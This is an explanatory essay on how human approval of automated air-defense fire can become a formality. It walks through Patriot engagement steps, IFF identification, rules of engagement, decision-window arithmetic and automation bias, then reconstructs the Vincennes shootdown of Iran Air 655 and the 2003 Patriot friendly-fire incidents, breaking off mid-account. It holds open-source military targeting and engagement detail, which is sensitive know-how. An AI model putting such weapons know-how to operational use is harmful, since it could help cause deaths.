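# When decision speed turns human authorization of automated weapons into a formality

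## How an air-defense weapon is authorized to fire, and how approval can lose its effect

When a computer finds and selects a weapon's targets, human authorization means that a person approves each shot or stands ready to stop it. Its purpose is to prevent attacks on targets the computer has chosen wrongly. This works only if the person can recognize a wrong target and has the time and willingness to prevent the attack. Otherwise approval becomes a formality, because the person would almost never withhold it when the computer is wrong, and the result is almost always the same as if the weapon had fired by itself.

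Air defense, the protection of ships, troops and cities against aircraft and missiles, has long had this problem. Its targets move so fast that armed forces gave much of the work to computers decades ago. In errors that became public, a U.S. cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet in 2003. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated. Similar questions now arise where AI software proposes targets to military staff, and where a person has to approve the actions of a fast AI system.

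### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one firing decision against one target, from detection to the result. In the Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that the U.S. Army first fielded in 1984, machine and crew divide this work. The crew runs a Patriot battery from a single truck-mounted shelter with two operator consoles. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student case study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Bertuccelli, 2004), one officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while an assistant helps with the information on each target and fires the missile.

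First the radar searches its sector and detects an object. The crew contributes to this step mainly by setting up the computer beforehand. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), operators enter the areas to watch, the terrain that blocks the radar's view, the priorities and the "engagement doctrines". This means they settle part of the firing decision before any target appears.

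The computer then combines successive radar returns into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and height, with an assigned number. Because the computer infers each track, it can be wrong, and interference can even produce a track where there is no object. The operators watch the tracks on a display and can delete any they distrust.

The next steps are classification and identification. The system classifies a track by using radar measurements to determine what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification means determining whose it is. The main electronic aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded question. Another U.S. Army manual, FM 44-46, lists the possible results. The equipment first sends a question in Mode 4, a secure military mode, and a correct answer means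 a friend. If it doesn't get one, it tries Mode 3, which civilian aircraft also use, and an answer there means a possible friend. A wrong answer or silence means "unknown".

An identification friend or foe (IFF) query cannot identify an aircraft as an enemy. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder and a hostile bomber both come out as unknown, so they have to be told apart by other means. The Patriot operator can repeat the query, review the aircraft's flight path, or change the identity assigned to its track. Other units, such as radar aircraft, may have more information. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* recommends separating friend from foe as early as possible, because that leaves more chances to engage. It also urges "great caution" with autonomous identification, to prevent friendly fire.

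The computer then works out which tracks are hostile and threatening, ranks them in the order the battery should engage them, and shows the operators the result as a recommendation.

Approval depends on orders as well as on the display. Rules of engagement state when and against what a force may fire, and commanders tighten or loosen them through three standard settings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined these in an edition of their air-defense doctrine that predates the 2023 revision:

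- Weapons hold: units fire only in self-defense or on a superior's order.
- Weapons tight, the normal setting: units fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

Under weapons free, a track that doesn't answer an IFF query is a permissible target unless someone finds evidence that it is friendly, whereas weapons tight requires evidence that it is hostile. Under the doctrine, a senior commander holds the authority to approve fire and can delegate it. Against ballistic missiles, that authority should go to the lowest practical level because time is so short, so the decision may fall to the person with the least time to consult anyone.

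After approval, the computer sends the launch command, and the radar tracks the interceptor and helps guide it to the target. The operator can still stop the engagement with a "hold fire" command, which also destroys a missile already in flight. "Cease fire" prevents further launches but lets a missile in flight continue, and "engage hold" blocks automatic launches against one chosen track.

The last step is to assess the result and decide whether to fire again. Operators can select "shoot-look-shoot", which means firing one missile, checking the result, and firing another if necessary. They can also fire two missiles as quickly as possible, which improves the odds of a hit but removes the check between shots.

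### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

The Patriot's two firing modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only on command, which engineers call management by consent and military writers call having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it, which engineers call management by exception and military writers call having a human "on the loop".

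John Hawley, a U.S. Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the automatic mode was a poor fit for most of the system's work. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the mode's logic to Safeguard, an American defense that would have intercepted nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where classification and identification errors are much more likely. Hawley calls the software "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also offers few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the process while it runs.

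Hawley still accepts the case for the automatic mode. Ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to work through each step. In a mass attack, operators who insist on controlling every shot may lose the battle.

Semi-automatic mode does not guarantee much human control either. According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, the Patriot has a separate setting for identification, which can also be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore approve every shot by hand at targets that only the computer had identified as hostile. In Hawley's judgment, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the selected mode.

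### The decision window

The decision window is the time left to a person between receiving usable information and the last moment at which firing could still work. For a target flying straight at the defender, a simple formula gives its length:

decision window = (detection range − last useful intercept range) ÷ target speed − delays

The delays are the time for tracking, communication and launch, including the interceptor's own flight to the meeting point.

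Suppose radar detects a missile at 25 kilometers, flying at 300 meters per second, and the defender has to hit it at least 5 kilometers away. The missile covers those 20 kilometers in about 67 seconds. If the delays take up 35 seconds, about 32 seconds remain for the decision. If four such missiles arrive together and one person decides on them in turn, that person has about 8 seconds for each.

The delays stay the same when the target speeds up. If the missile flies twice as fast, it crosses the same 20 kilometers in 33 seconds, which is less than the delays alone, so no window remains. The window also disappears if the slower missile flies so low that the radar first detects it at 15 kilometers. Extending the detection range by 10 kilometers would lengthen the original window from 32 seconds to about 65.

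Times in real systems vary widely around this example. Bertuccelli gives rough times for a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile: 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for verification and identification, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The Iraqi missiles in the study flew for between three and seven minutes. A crew could take the full minute to verify and identify many of these missiles, but not if it faced several at once.

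The Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that some navies carry as a last defense against missiles, is at the other extreme. Watts and Bode list a range of 2 kilometers and a response time of 5 to 6 seconds. A missile at 300 meters per second covers that distance in under 7 seconds, which leaves a person a second or so at most. That is too little time to approve each shot, so the human decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic. For the French Crotale missile system, with a reported response time of 6 seconds, Watts and Bode describe the operator's role as a "time-restricted veto". These figures come from open sources, and the true capabilities are often secret.

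Even with half a minute to decide, an operator has less time than that to think, because they may have watched an uneventful screen for hours and must first work out what is going on. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as almost a full day of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". And if the only evidence on the screen is the computer's own label, looking at it for another thirty seconds will not reveal that the label is wrong.

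### When an approval is a formality

Hawley reports that American air-defense units have long had to keep their weapons under "positive human control", but that nobody clearly defined this requirement and officials treat it as met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. A more useful test measures how often the person at the console refuses wrong recommendations and how often they refuse right ones.

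Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 10 are wrong. One operator refuses 2% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. Another refuses 2% of the right ones but 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Refuses 2% of both kinds | Refuses 60% of wrong, 2% of right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots prevented, out of 10 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Right shots prevented, out of 990 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Share of all recommendations approved | 98.0% | 97.4% |

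The first operator's approval is a formality, because that operator would prevent only about one error in every 5,000 recommendations. The second operator prevents most errors. Yet the two approve almost the same share of recommendations, so neither a high approval rate nor an occasional refusal shows, on its own, how well an operator reviews them.

The second rate matters because refusals can do harm too. Someone who refused 60% of everything would also stop six wrong shots, but they would stop 594 right ones as well, and the defense would collapse. Bertuccelli writes that a Patriot crew might compare a missile that gets through, which could kill thousands, with a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft, which would kill fewer than ten people. Given those numbers, a crew has good reason to approve when in doubt. An airliner with hundreds aboard changes the comparison, but only if the crew suspects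 the target may be one.

The first rate is hard to measure because wrong recommendations are rare, and usually nobody knows that one was wrong until after the shot. An armed force that wants to measure it has to plant known errors in exercises or simulators and count how many its crews catch.

### Automation bias and trust calibration

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system does not flag, despite available contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, such as when an operator approves a shot at a climbing airliner because the system labeled it "hostile", and errors of omission, such as when an operator overlooks an attacker because no alarm sounded.

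Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. It also found that this happens to both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not prevent it. Later experiments have measured the effect in people who approve machine recommendations.

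Mistaken approvals can have causes other than bias. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that apparent complacency may come from difficult decisions under uncertainty. In the figures above, for example, the careful operator refuses about 26 recommendations in 1,000, but only 6 of those recommendations are wrong. More than three-quarters of the refusals are therefore mistakes, even though this operator is doing the job well. A crew that hears about each needless refusal, and seldom learns of an error it prevented, has good reason to stop refusing.

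A crew needs calibrated trust, which means that its reliance on a system matches the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. An overall record can hide a weak spot. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 concern routine targets and include one error, while the other 50 arise in crowded or unusual conditions and include nine. The system is right 99% of the time overall but wrong in 18% of the crowded or unusual cases. An operator who trusts the average will check too little in those cases. Hawley argues that crews have to learn these differences through experience, and also warns that too little trust can cripple a defense against a mass attack.

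Three pressures can make an approval more of a formality, and each has a different remedy. When an operator has too little time to finish a check, earlier detection or a slower procedure would help. Too many alerts divide an operator's time and attention, even if each target would be manageable alone, and fewer alerts or more operators would relieve that. An operator who misplaces trust in the system may have time to check and not use it, so extra seconds would change little. In real engagements these pressures often occur together, and the first inquiry to face that difficulty concerned a warship whose crew had only minutes to identify an approaching aircraft.

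## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the U.S. Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar, computers and missiles and can track several hundred objects at once. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately from take-off to impact, but Captain Will Rogers ordered the shot because he believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending to attack his ship.

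Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry and finished it within a month. General George Crist, who commanded U.S. forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then added their own judgments, called endorsements. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Fogarty's report and both endorsements.

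### The rules after USS Stark

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit an American frigate, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. According to Crowe, commanders learned that they could act on signs of "hostile intent" without waiting for someone to shoot at them, and that they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships.

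Crowe calls this a clarification, but in practice it let a captain fire based on his judgment of what an aircraft was going to do, and it made waiting too long a failure of duty. The United States also warned airlines in September 1987 that aircraft that did not answer radio calls might be at risk, so silence now counted against a pilot. In April 1988, after a day of fighting between the two navies, President Reagan widened the rules again. American ships could now fire on Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant vessels, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office.

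The crew of Vincennes also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. In the month before the shootdown, U.S. ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, even though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week.

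### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Four minutes earlier, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery had opened fire on Iranian gunboats. If the flight had left on time, it would have passed before the shooting started, and Rochlin concludes that the passengers would probably have survived.

Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 kilometers) away, and an operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable but did not recognize the flight. Cox attributes this partly to the late departure, the dark control room and a difference in time zones.

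About three minutes after detection, the supervisor announced that the aircraft had answered an IFF query in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used. But Flight 655 answered only in Mode 3, with a code the airport's control tower had assigned. The supervisor had selected the airliner on a separate IFF console as it left the runway, but the area this console queried did not move with the aircraft, so the console kept querying Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship.

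The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the senior officers, repeated the query and received only the Mode 3 code. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3, so this did not disprove the F-14 report. Another crew member labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

The captain's air-defense adviser then told headquarters in Bahrain that the ship would shoot at 20 nautical miles unless the fighter turned away. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional naval commander, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Less had no live data link to Vincennes and could not check what the aircraft was, so his approval was only a formality in identifying the target.

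At about the same time, an officer in the control room noticed that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The warnings brought no answer. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on the air-traffic-control frequencies. The pilot was busy with the climb and was probably talking to controllers. Even if he was listening, he may not have known the warnings were for him, because most addressed an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter". In a 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, David Evans, a critic of the official account, cites the Navy's later report to the international civil aviation authority. According to that report, only one message was clear enough that the pilot could not have mistaken it for a message to someone else.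 The frigate USS Sides sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

When the aircraft reached 20 nautical miles, the adviser asked to fire. Rogers waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of an F-14. He had the crew point a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which usually made Iranian military pilots turn back. Airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects such a beam, and Flight 655 flew on.

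Captain Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The coordinator then began to report that it was descending, and repeated this at every gap on the voice circuit until he was shouting. According to Crowe, Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles left the ship when the airliner was 10 nautical miles away and hit it at 8 nautical miles.

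### Why accurate sensors did not help

At the moment of firing, the picture in the computer and the picture in the captain's mind differed in almost every respect:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's report later that day |
| Speed | 385 knots, rising slowly | Rising; 445 knots in the later report |
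| IFF reply | Mode 3 only, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, which suggested an F-14 |
| Course | Steady | Turning into an attack position |

Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and Crowe stresses that nobody had ever claimed it could. The F-14 label came from the crew. Fogarty writes that if Rogers had relied on the ship's computer data alone, he might not have fired. Automation bias does not explain this case, because the captain trusted crew members who were mistaken while Aegis had the right numbers.

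Those numbers reached the captain only after operators read them from their consoles over an internal voice circuit to the adviser, who then briefed him. The Navy had intended this circuit for a few senior positions, but many others had joined it, and the sound became so poor that the crew had to keep switching between two circuits. The adviser also had to report both battles to headquarters by radio, which left less time to assess the aircraft.

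The ship had another position for checking air-defense data, but Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer out of it to serve as the adviser. The replacement had not finished qualifying for the job. According to Fogarty, the coordinator saw the replacement as weak and took the lead, and everyone accepted the coordinator's reports.

The displays made it harder to catch the error. Four large screens showed a map without altitudes. A small readout on each console gave only the current altitude, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to know whether an aircraft was climbing. The map showed the airway, which was 20 nautical miles wide, as a single line. Flight 655 was inside the airway, a little over 3 nautical miles from the center, but Rogers believed that airliners kept to the center line and found the deviation suspicious.

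Rogers had his own screen set to follow the gunboats and generally left the readouts to his operators. The adviser had a readout directly in front of him, and Crist found that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the people who told him it was descending.

### Explanations for the reports of descent

Fogarty could not reconcile the recordings with the crew's testimony and asked Navy medical officers for help. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had distorted the data in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which he called "scenario fulfillment". The phrase also appears in Crist's endorsement, which quotes the medical officers, but Crowe does not use it.

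On this account, the F-14 label shaped how the crew interpreted all later information. A fighter that ignores warnings looks determined to attack, whereas an airliner may be on another frequency. Someone who expects an attack also expects the aircraft to descend. The coordinator had no doubt that it was an F-14, and Crist thought he could not have been reading the altitude from his display when he reported a descent, because the display showed a climb.

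Fogarty also considered a simpler error. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on the readout. This is plausible because in the last minute the range fell from about 15 to 10 nautical miles while the altitude rose from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet, so a listener who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have thought the aircraft was descending.

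Rogers blamed a change of track number. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that drew on interviews with Rogers, reconstructs how it could have happened:

- Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while USS Sides entered the same aircraft into the shared data network as 4131.
- The Aegis computer recognized that the two tracks were one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474. It did not alert anyone to the change.
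- Another ship then gave 4474 to a U.S. Navy A-6 attack jet, which was descending far to the southeast.
- Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the old number and read out the movements of the Navy jet.

The recordings support part of this account. One operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when that number belonged to a jet 110 nautical miles away that was flying at 448 knots. That speed is much closer to the 445 knots in the ship's later report than to any speed the airliner reached. Cox also accepts the mix-up. But Evans points out that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the jet appeared under that number, so the mix-up cannot explain his original plan, though it could explain why the crew began to say the aircraft was descending.

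The number of witnesses also makes the error hard to explain. Rogers, in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), quotes the medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misread their displays in the same way. Five psychologists who testified to Congress did think that predictable errors under stress had contributed, but they relied on the official documents and had not examined the crew.

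However, the five witnesses' errors may not have been separate. Crowe notes that three of them supported the coordinator's account but may not have reached it independently, and they could all have heard one insistent voice on the circuit. Memory may also have made their accounts more alike. Several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one such memory to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when it was falling into the sea. The recordings cannot settle the question, because they do not show what the captain and his adviser had selected on their own consoles.

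### Crowe's case that the errors were not decisive

Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but thought that correcting them would not have changed the result. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Without the false Mode 2 reply, the captain would still have faced a possible attacker, because a hostile pilot can send a civilian code or none at all. Iranian fighters had sent no code when they threatened U.S. ships in April. In Crowe's view, the aircraft's presence in an airway proved little, since airways covered more than half the Gulf and an attacker might use one as cover.

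Crowe found the altitude error the most puzzling, but he doubted that it was decisive. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 nautical miles away could still attack, and the false reports came only in the last half minute. He thought the important facts were that the ship was already fighting and that an aircraft from a military airfield was heading straight for it and ignoring warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft. Given what Rogers believed, Crowe wrote, "there was no other prudent or responsible course". He held Iran mainly responsible for starting the sea battle and letting an airliner fly into it.

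The argument is reasonable, because a captain who waits for certainty may lose his ship. But most of the facts on Crowe's list fitted an airliner just as well. Any flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would take off from that airfield and fly toward Vincennes, which had moved to within a mile of the center of the airway. An airliner would not send out a fighter's radar signals, and its pilot could easily miss a call on a distress frequency. Altitude was more useful evidence, and Fogarty names it as one of the best signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

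Crowe's reasoning also implies that human approval could have prevented very little. If correct information about the label, the IFF reply and the altitude would not have changed the decision, then almost any silent aircraft on that course would have been shot down. Rogers's behavior suggests that he had more freedom to decide than this. He had said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held back when the aircraft reached that range. Over the next minute and a half, the aircraft came closer and the crew reported that it was descending. Nobody can tell which influenced him more, but Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

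Fogarty recommended that no one be punished. Crist issued a mild letter of censure to the adviser for passing on unchecked information, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Investigators reached the opposite conclusion about the captain of USS Gettysburg, whose crew shot down an American jet in 2024.

### The view from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes and shared its track data. Its commander, David Carlson, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he told Evans that he had judged it "not a threat" because it was slow and climbing, it was sending out no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. It was also well within range of his missiles.

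Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner, but Carlson's own account is that he thought it was a harmless F-14. Some of his crew recognized the code as a commercial flight's, but he learned this only after the missiles had hit. One of them recalled that he and a colleague had told a senior officer on the ship, who did not remember hearing it.

Carlson's judgment shows that an officer could reach a different conclusion from the same data in the same few minutes, even with the aircraft mislabeled. But his situation was easier, because nobody was attacking his ship and the aircraft's course would take it past Sides and almost directly over Vincennes. A mistaken decision to wait would have had less serious consequences for him.

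Carlson had read the situation better than the crew of Vincennes, but he kept his doubts to himself, partly because of the cruiser's advanced equipment. He was astonished to hear that Vincennes intended to fire, then reasoned that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he did not. He accepted some of the blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported his regret that he "did not think to push for a reevaluation" of the IFF reply.

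### Did the captain create his own shortage of time?

Crowe attributed the short decision window to geography, because a ship close to a foreign airfield has little warning of aircraft taking off. Critics answer that Rogers chose to be there. Evans writes that Vincennes ran north at high speed for half an hour after Iranian gunboats fired near its helicopter. The pilot testified that the helicopter had flown closer to the boats than its orders allowed. Vincennes then crossed into Iranian waters, and Rogers received permission to fire at the boats a minute before they turned toward him.

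Later official statements support much of this. Crowe conceded to Congress in 1992 that the ship had entered Iranian waters but argued that it had a right to be there. Cox writes that the move violated standing orders and that Less did not know about it when he gave permission to fire at the boats.

Every 10 nautical miles of extra distance would have given the crew more than a minute and a half, because the airliner covered about 6 nautical miles a minute near the end. Extra time alone might not have saved the flight, since the correct altitude had been on the consoles all along and nobody senior looked at it. The gunboat battle probably did more harm than the lost distance. It occupied Captain Rogers's attention and his screen, and it made an approaching aircraft look like part of a joint attack. Rogers was aware of the aircraft for only about three minutes and 40 seconds of the roughly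 seven minutes between detection and firing.

### What the Navy changed and measured: TADMUS

Fogarty recommended that the large screens be able to show altitude and that the IFF query area follow the selected aircraft. Crowe asked for displays that separate crucial information from the rest. The Navy also started a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly, et al., 1996) describes the program's early simulator tests with experienced officers. Under time pressure, they mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first assessment of a threat when new information contradicted it. Errors like those on Vincennes can therefore happen without an unusually poor crew or real combat.

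The researchers designed new displays for the captain and the officer who directs the ship's weapons. An arrow beside each altitude showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and a side view plotted its earlier path, so nobody had to remember old readings. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it, to make officers notice facts that did not fit. The researchers left the decisions to the officers and tried to keep the software from filtering the data.

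Eight expert teams tested an early version, each working through two scenarios with the new displays and two without. All the scenarios involved many ambiguous aircraft and little time. With the new displays, the teams spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These differences were statistically significant, but Morrison and colleagues could not tell which parts of the display had produced them. More defensive action is an improvement only if the crew has identified the threat correctly, and the results do not show how often a team would refuse to fire on an airliner that someone had labeled a fighter.

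Other TADMUS experiments tested training. Johnston, Paris and Smith reported in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999) that training and displays had each improved performance, and they were testing the two together. Their teams practiced passing information and backing each other up, then replayed each scenario and corrected their own mistakes. The rules of engagement caused a recurring difficulty because they required a crew to confirm that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Gulf, an aircraft could often be close enough to attack before it left that airspace.

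## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot systems misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as enemy missiles. Their crews relied on these identifications and shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking it. The two shootdowns began with computer errors, whereas the Vincennes crew had misread correct data from their computer.

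The Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, notes that they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The computer's label therefore affected what a crew was allowed to do. The crew could fire in self-defense at a target labeled an anti-radiation missile, but an unknown aircraft was someone else's responsibility.

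### The Tornado, 22 March

The Royal Air Force jet, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, but still 22 March in Greenwich time, which official documents use. The RAF held a board of inquiry that shared information with U.S. Army investigators, and the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the board's findings.

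The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the system began to track the Tornado. The symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. An IFF query brought no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile. It hit the jet at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot began to descend, and killed both men aboard. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) puts the aircraft about 16 miles from the battery.

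Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a much shorter time for this decision, "less than 10 seconds", in a passage about how little time crews have against ballistic missiles. He does not say what point he is counting from. The board's figure of a minute is better supported, because it comes from an investigation of this one engagement that had the crew's account and the jet's data recorder.

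### Why a descending jet looked like a missile

The Patriot's computer classifies a track mainly by how it moves. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the computer calculates altitude, speed and trajectory from the radar data, and uses them to tell aircraft from missiles, distinguish types of missile and predict where a missile will land. It then displays the result as an icon.

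An anti-radiation missile loses height as it flies toward the radar. A jet descending toward an airfield beyond or beside the battery can do the same for a while. Narrow criteria might still separate the two by speed or angle of descent. But the criteria in the Patriot's computer were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in service around the world, which made them "very broad", and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces in the entire war, so any track the system labeled as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was an error. The crew could not have known this on the third day of the air campaign.

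The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's flight path changed. A missile keeps heading for the radar, while a landing aircraft has to level off or turn. A few more seconds could therefore have saved the jet even if the crew had trusted the computer completely.

Waiting was also risky, since a real missile would have kept coming. Patriot training dealt with this risk by teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats but included little on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), says testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or added it to operator training.

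### The missing checks

A correct Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the mission. The RAF had procedures for returning with a broken IFF, but the crew could have followed them only if they knew it was broken.

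Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the board counted this omission as a contributory factor. Its importance is uncertain, because a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The failed IFF query was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile. When the crew saw the missile symbol and then noted that the track had not answered, they were in effect counting the same fact twice.

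Only someone outside the battery could have provided a truly independent check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, and had no access to the wider air picture. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. If the crew had known that two jets were returning together, it would have had good reason to doubt that the second was a missile. The board thought it likely that a fuller air picture would have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

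According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, without negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but listed those rules among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and its operation. It found the rules "not robust enough" to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft in self-defense. The crew's approval was close to a formality because, once the computer had mislabeled the aircraft and the IFF query had failed, a crew that followed its rules and training would fire.

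### The F-16, 24 March

In the next incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot disabled the radar with an anti-radiation missile, without injuring any soldiers. Some later accounts date the incident to 25 March.

Much less is known about the Patriot's side of this incident. The Defense Science Board states only that the target was a Patriot "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". It doesn't say what the Patriot's screen showed or whether anyone there meant to fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to approve or stop a shot. No official account confirms this explanation.

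An article on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes Patriot radars repeatedly locking on to allied aircraft. Pilots tried to break the lock by maneuvering hard and calling the radar planes that controlled the airspace. The Air Force insisted that this F-16 pilot had not known the radar was American.

The pilot could have used those radio calls as a check, if there was time. Otherwise he was in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, with one sign of an attack and a good reason to shoot first. The incident is also one example of what an anti-radiation missile can do to a Patriot battery. The battery lost a radar and no one was killed, though another hit could easily have killed soldiers.

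### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. Hawley writes that they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another Navy pilot were flying F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after bombing targets in Baghdad. Their route crossed the Karbala Gap, where Patriot batteries had moved up to protect advancing troops from a feared chemical attack. According to a reconstruction by CNA (2018), a research center that analyzes operations for the U.S. Navy, an E-3 radar plane tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. The Patriot also tracked them, but it classified them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the E-3's. It then classified the lead jet as a ballistic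 missile that would land inside the area it was defending.

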